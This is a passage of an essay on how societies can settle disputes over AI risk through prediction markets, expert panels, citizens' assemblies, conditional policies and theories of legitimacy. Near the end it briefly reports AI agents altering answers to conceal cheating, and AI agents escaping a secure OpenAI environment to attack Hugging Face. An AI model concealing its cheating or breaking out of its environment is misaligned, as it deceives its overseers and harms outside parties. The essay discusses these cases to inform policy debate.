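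A prediction market can even be run without ever observing the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes one that closes at a random moment and pays most traders according to how well they predicted the final forecast, on the assumption that the last trader knows the most, having seen everyone else's forecasts. But *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that traders in such markets have a reason to be honest only if they started with the same credences. The two sides in the AI dispute started with very different ones, and a sceptic who expected the last trader to be worried would do best to pretend to be worried too.

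### Experts for the facts, politicians for the decision

Futarchy has seen little practical use. Most governments instead have expert bodies assess the facts and elected politicians decide what to do about them. For example, a drug agency can estimate how many patients a vaccine would harm, and ministers can decide whether to buy it.

The leading example for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and had over 100 expert contributors. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), the experts had full discretion over its content, while 29 countries and three international bodies each nominated a member of an advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report endorses no particular policy.

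Experts can't leave values out entirely. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists who accept a hypothesis must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could report a probability and leave the decision to others. For AI, that would mean publishing the range of specialists' estimates, since a single agreed figure would hide how much they disagree.

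The discursive dilemma can also affect a panel's advice. Suppose one expert thinks that advanced AI will develop dangerous aims and that nobody could contain an AI that had them. A second accepts only the first claim, and a third accepts only the second. Two of the three experts accept each claim, but only one accepts the conclusion that AI will escape control. The panel will issue a warning if it votes on the claims, but not if it votes on the conclusion. List describes the same problem for a panel on global warming.

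The more common objection is that choosing the experts is itself political. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI, and AP (2026) reported that the United States strongly objected. *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* says that the 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by three UN bodies. The process was careful, but anyone choosing 40 people from 2,600 could easily assemble a panel that leans towards or away from concern about AI risk. A government can also ignore the experts. *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a commentary, says that the United States backed the first International AI Safety Report but declined to back the 2026 edition.

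Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and in September 2026 he urged the Security Council to act against what he called an "unprecedented threat". A sceptic could fairly ask whether someone who campaigns for action should lead the assessment. But a rule against experts with strong opinions would exclude many of those who know most. It might be better to let each side nominate half the panel and have the members write a joint account of where they disagree.

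### Citizens' assemblies on AI

A *citizens' assembly* puts the question to ordinary people instead. Organisers choose the members by lottery so that the group resembles the population. Members hear from experts on different sides, discuss the issue in small groups and make recommendations. They have more time to learn than most voters, and they don't have to seek re-election.

Several such groups have discussed AI. In 2019 two British citizens' juries, each with 18 people, spent five days choosing between AI systems. The choice separated facts from values unusually well, because the organisers told the jurors how accurate each system was and how well it could explain its decisions, then asked which they preferred. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, the jurors chose accuracy. For selecting job applicants and deciding how to treat offenders, they valued explanations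 at least as much. In 2024 Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen citizens to advise on European AI policy.

Much less is known about how these discussions change people's minds about AI. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University surveyed about 1,500 people in four countries before and after they discussed chatbots. By the end, majorities in each country accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a chatbot. But the discussions covered how chatbots should behave and didn't address whether AI might kill everyone.

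People have changed their views substantially in meetings on other subjects. In 2019 researchers brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend. Among the Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to enter legally fell from about 80% to 40%. The specialists and forecasters in the eight-week debate about AI risk hardly changed their minds, perhaps because they arrived with settled opinions that most members of a citizens' assembly would not have.

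An assembly would be especially useful to a belief-driven minority, whose members usually think that other people would agree with them if they studied the question. If several assemblies heard balanced evidence and most participants became much more worried, the minority could say that informed citizens shared its fear. If the participants remained calm, the minority would have to explain why. But the organisers would still have to choose which experts to invite, so sceptics might dispute the result for the same reason they would dispute a panel's report.

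A country could also combine the two approaches. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) suspect that neither experts nor the public alone can choose the values that AI systems should follow. They suggest, for example, that the public could identify the relevant considerations and experts could add any that were missing. For AI risk, experts might estimate the danger of several policies while an assembly decides how much danger is acceptable.

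### Agreeing in advance what would change the policy

Another option is a *conditional policy*, which lets future events settle part of the dispute. Both sides agree now that the government will act if a specified warning sign appears, even if they disagree about how likely it is to appear.

In the town that voted on slowing down AI, the sceptics put the risk of disaster at 0.1% and the worried group put it at 20%. A slowdown cost each person 1 unit and prevented a loss of 100. Suppose that if a disaster is coming, there is an 80% chance that a warning sign will appear in time for a slowdown to prevent it. If no disaster is coming, there is a 4% chance of a false alarm. The town could compromise on a half-strength slowdown, with half the cost and half the chance of preventing the disaster, or it could agree to slow down fully if the sign appears:

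| Policy | Expected gain per person, on the sceptics' estimate | Expected gain per person, on the worried group's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Half-strength slowdown now | −0.45 | +9.5 |
| Full slowdown now | −0.9 | +19 |
| Full slowdown if the sign appears | +0.04 | +15.8 |

Both sides prefer the conditional policy to the compromise. The sceptics slightly prefer it to doing nothing, because the sign would raise their estimate to about 2%, which is enough to make a slowdown worthwhile. They also think the town will probably never have to pay for one. The policy passes the test that Gilboa and colleagues proposed for trades between people with different beliefs, since everyone would gain from it if they all shared any one credence above about 0.05%. A conditional policy would not help much with the data centre, where nobody disputes the facts.

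The main weakness of the conditional policy is that the sign may come too late. If there were a 20% chance of a timely warning before a disaster, the policy would be worth just 3.9 units to each worried person, and the sceptics would expect to lose slightly. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that once the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. An AI system might also hide the sign. Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that AI agents had already altered their answers to conceal cheating.

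The side that has to give something up may also break its promise. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a conditional policy, promising stronger safeguards once its models reached certain levels of ability and a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. In May 2025 it activated stricter protections for its new model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. But in February 2026 it replaced the policy with one that no longer committed it to pausing while competitors carried on. A law would be harder to abandon and would bind the competitors too.

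The US government has come close to making the release of new models conditional on tests. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess its abilities. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July 2026. The White House later announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). If the conditions are secret, neither campaigners nor sceptics can tell whether a model has met them.

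Agreeing on the sign beforehand matters because people tend to interpret events to suit their existing views. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked the software company Hugging Face from an internal environment that was supposed to be secure. Someone already worried about AI could see this as proof of the danger, while a sceptic could see an ordinary security failure that caused no catastrophe. If both had agreed a year earlier that such an escape would trigger a slowdown, they would have had much less to argue about.

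### When citizens dispute the facts

None of these procedures guarantees that the losing side will accept the result. The philosopher John Rawls held that citizens should justify important laws to one another using common sense and "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". This standard works for a law against lead in paint, but it helps less when people dispute the fact on which the decision depends.

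Kappel (2017), in *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy*, imagines a country of Affirmers and Deniers who share values but disagree about one crucial fact. They have debated it at length, and each group has a theory of why the other is wrong.

Kappel argues that people should be able to accept a legitimate decision even if they think it is mistaken. To play this role, it must be one that both sides can recognise as legitimate, and the way of reaching it must be better than chance at finding the right policy. He finds that every obvious basis for legitimacy can fail:

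| Basis for the decision | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The truth, or the most rational belief | Each group thinks its own belief qualifies |
| Any reasonable belief | Both groups may be reasonable, which leaves no single policy |
| Only the facts that both groups accept | The country may have to ignore the fact that matters most |
| A majority vote on the facts | The losers think the majority has been misled |
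| The judgement of experts | Each group trusts different experts |
| Whatever elected politicians believe | Their beliefs may be irresponsible |

Rawls's rule resembles the third basis. Applied to AI, it would prevent campaigners from justifying a halt by saying that AI will probably kill everyone, and the government from justifying further development by saying that AI is safe, because people dispute both claims. Kappel assumes that neither acting nor failing to act is favoured by default. A defender of the companies could object that a halt, unlike permission, forces people to stop what they are doing. Campaigners would reply that permission lets companies endanger everyone else.

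The sceptics in the town accept a risk of 0.1%, and the worried group agrees that it is at least that high. A risk of 0.1% would justify any measure that prevented the disaster and placed a burden of less than 0.1 units on each person. These shared beliefs would therefore support precautions with a small burden, such as safety tests, but not a long halt. Someone who believes the 20% estimate would find that recklessly inadequate.

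Kappel leaves the problem open. He suggests that different bases might work for different decisions, or that legitimacy could be a matter of degree. He also considers treating legitimacy as a desirable feature of a decision instead of a minimum requirement, because a country still has to choose some policy when no basis meets every condition. Jay Carlson similarly argues that it is sometimes right to respond to a political disagreement by adopting a policy rather than changing one's beliefs. A conditional policy is a good example, because people on both sides can support it without becoming less sure of their beliefs.

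### What a minority with strong beliefs can claim

If no procedure is sure to satisfy both sides, the minority can still ask for one that gives its evidence serious consideration. It can claim a right to be heard, because a majority that has never listened to the argument has little reason to think its own belief is more reliable than chance. It can also ask for an official investigation, as the voters who fear the dam could ask for an inspection of the concrete. After the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened, and the campaigners could expect a similar response even from politicians who thought extinction unlikely.

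It is harder to insist that a government publish its reasons. Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, gives the example of Anthony, who is conscripted by his country for a just war, though only senior politicians and diplomats know what makes it just. Brinkmann rejects the common assumption that citizens can always tell whether their government is acting legitimately. Some secrecy about AI is reasonable too, since a detailed account of how officials test for dangerous abilities could help people evade the tests. But a government can keep those details secret and still publish its estimate of the risk and what would change its mind, which the minority needs to know to point out a mistake.

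The minority can also ask for a date on which the government will review its decision. The majority gives up little by agreeing if its forecast is right. A review date gives the minority a reason to keep gathering evidence. If AI turns out to be less dangerous than the minority feared, the review also gives it an occasion to admit that.

Some defenders of the minority would go further. Kappel asks why either group should feel obliged to obey a decision that rests on what it considers an irresponsible view of the facts. Someone who expects the government's policy to kill her children may think a hearing and a review date are a poor substitute for stopping it. Critics can reply that the sceptics would have the same complaint if they lost. If people could disregard every law that depended on a fact they disputed, few laws would bind anyone.

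The disagreement is sharpest over protests that break the law. Rawls thought civil disobedience should normally be limited to clear and serious injustices, so that protesters could appeal to the majority's sense of justice. A disputed forecast doesn't fit that description well. The legal scholar Daniel Markovits defended a broader view in 2005, arguing that disobedience can be democratic when it makes a country reconsider a neglected political issue. On his view, campaigners who blocked a road because legislators refused to discuss AI risk might be justified. They would have a much weaker case if the legislature had heard them, investigated the danger, published its reasons and still voted against a halt.
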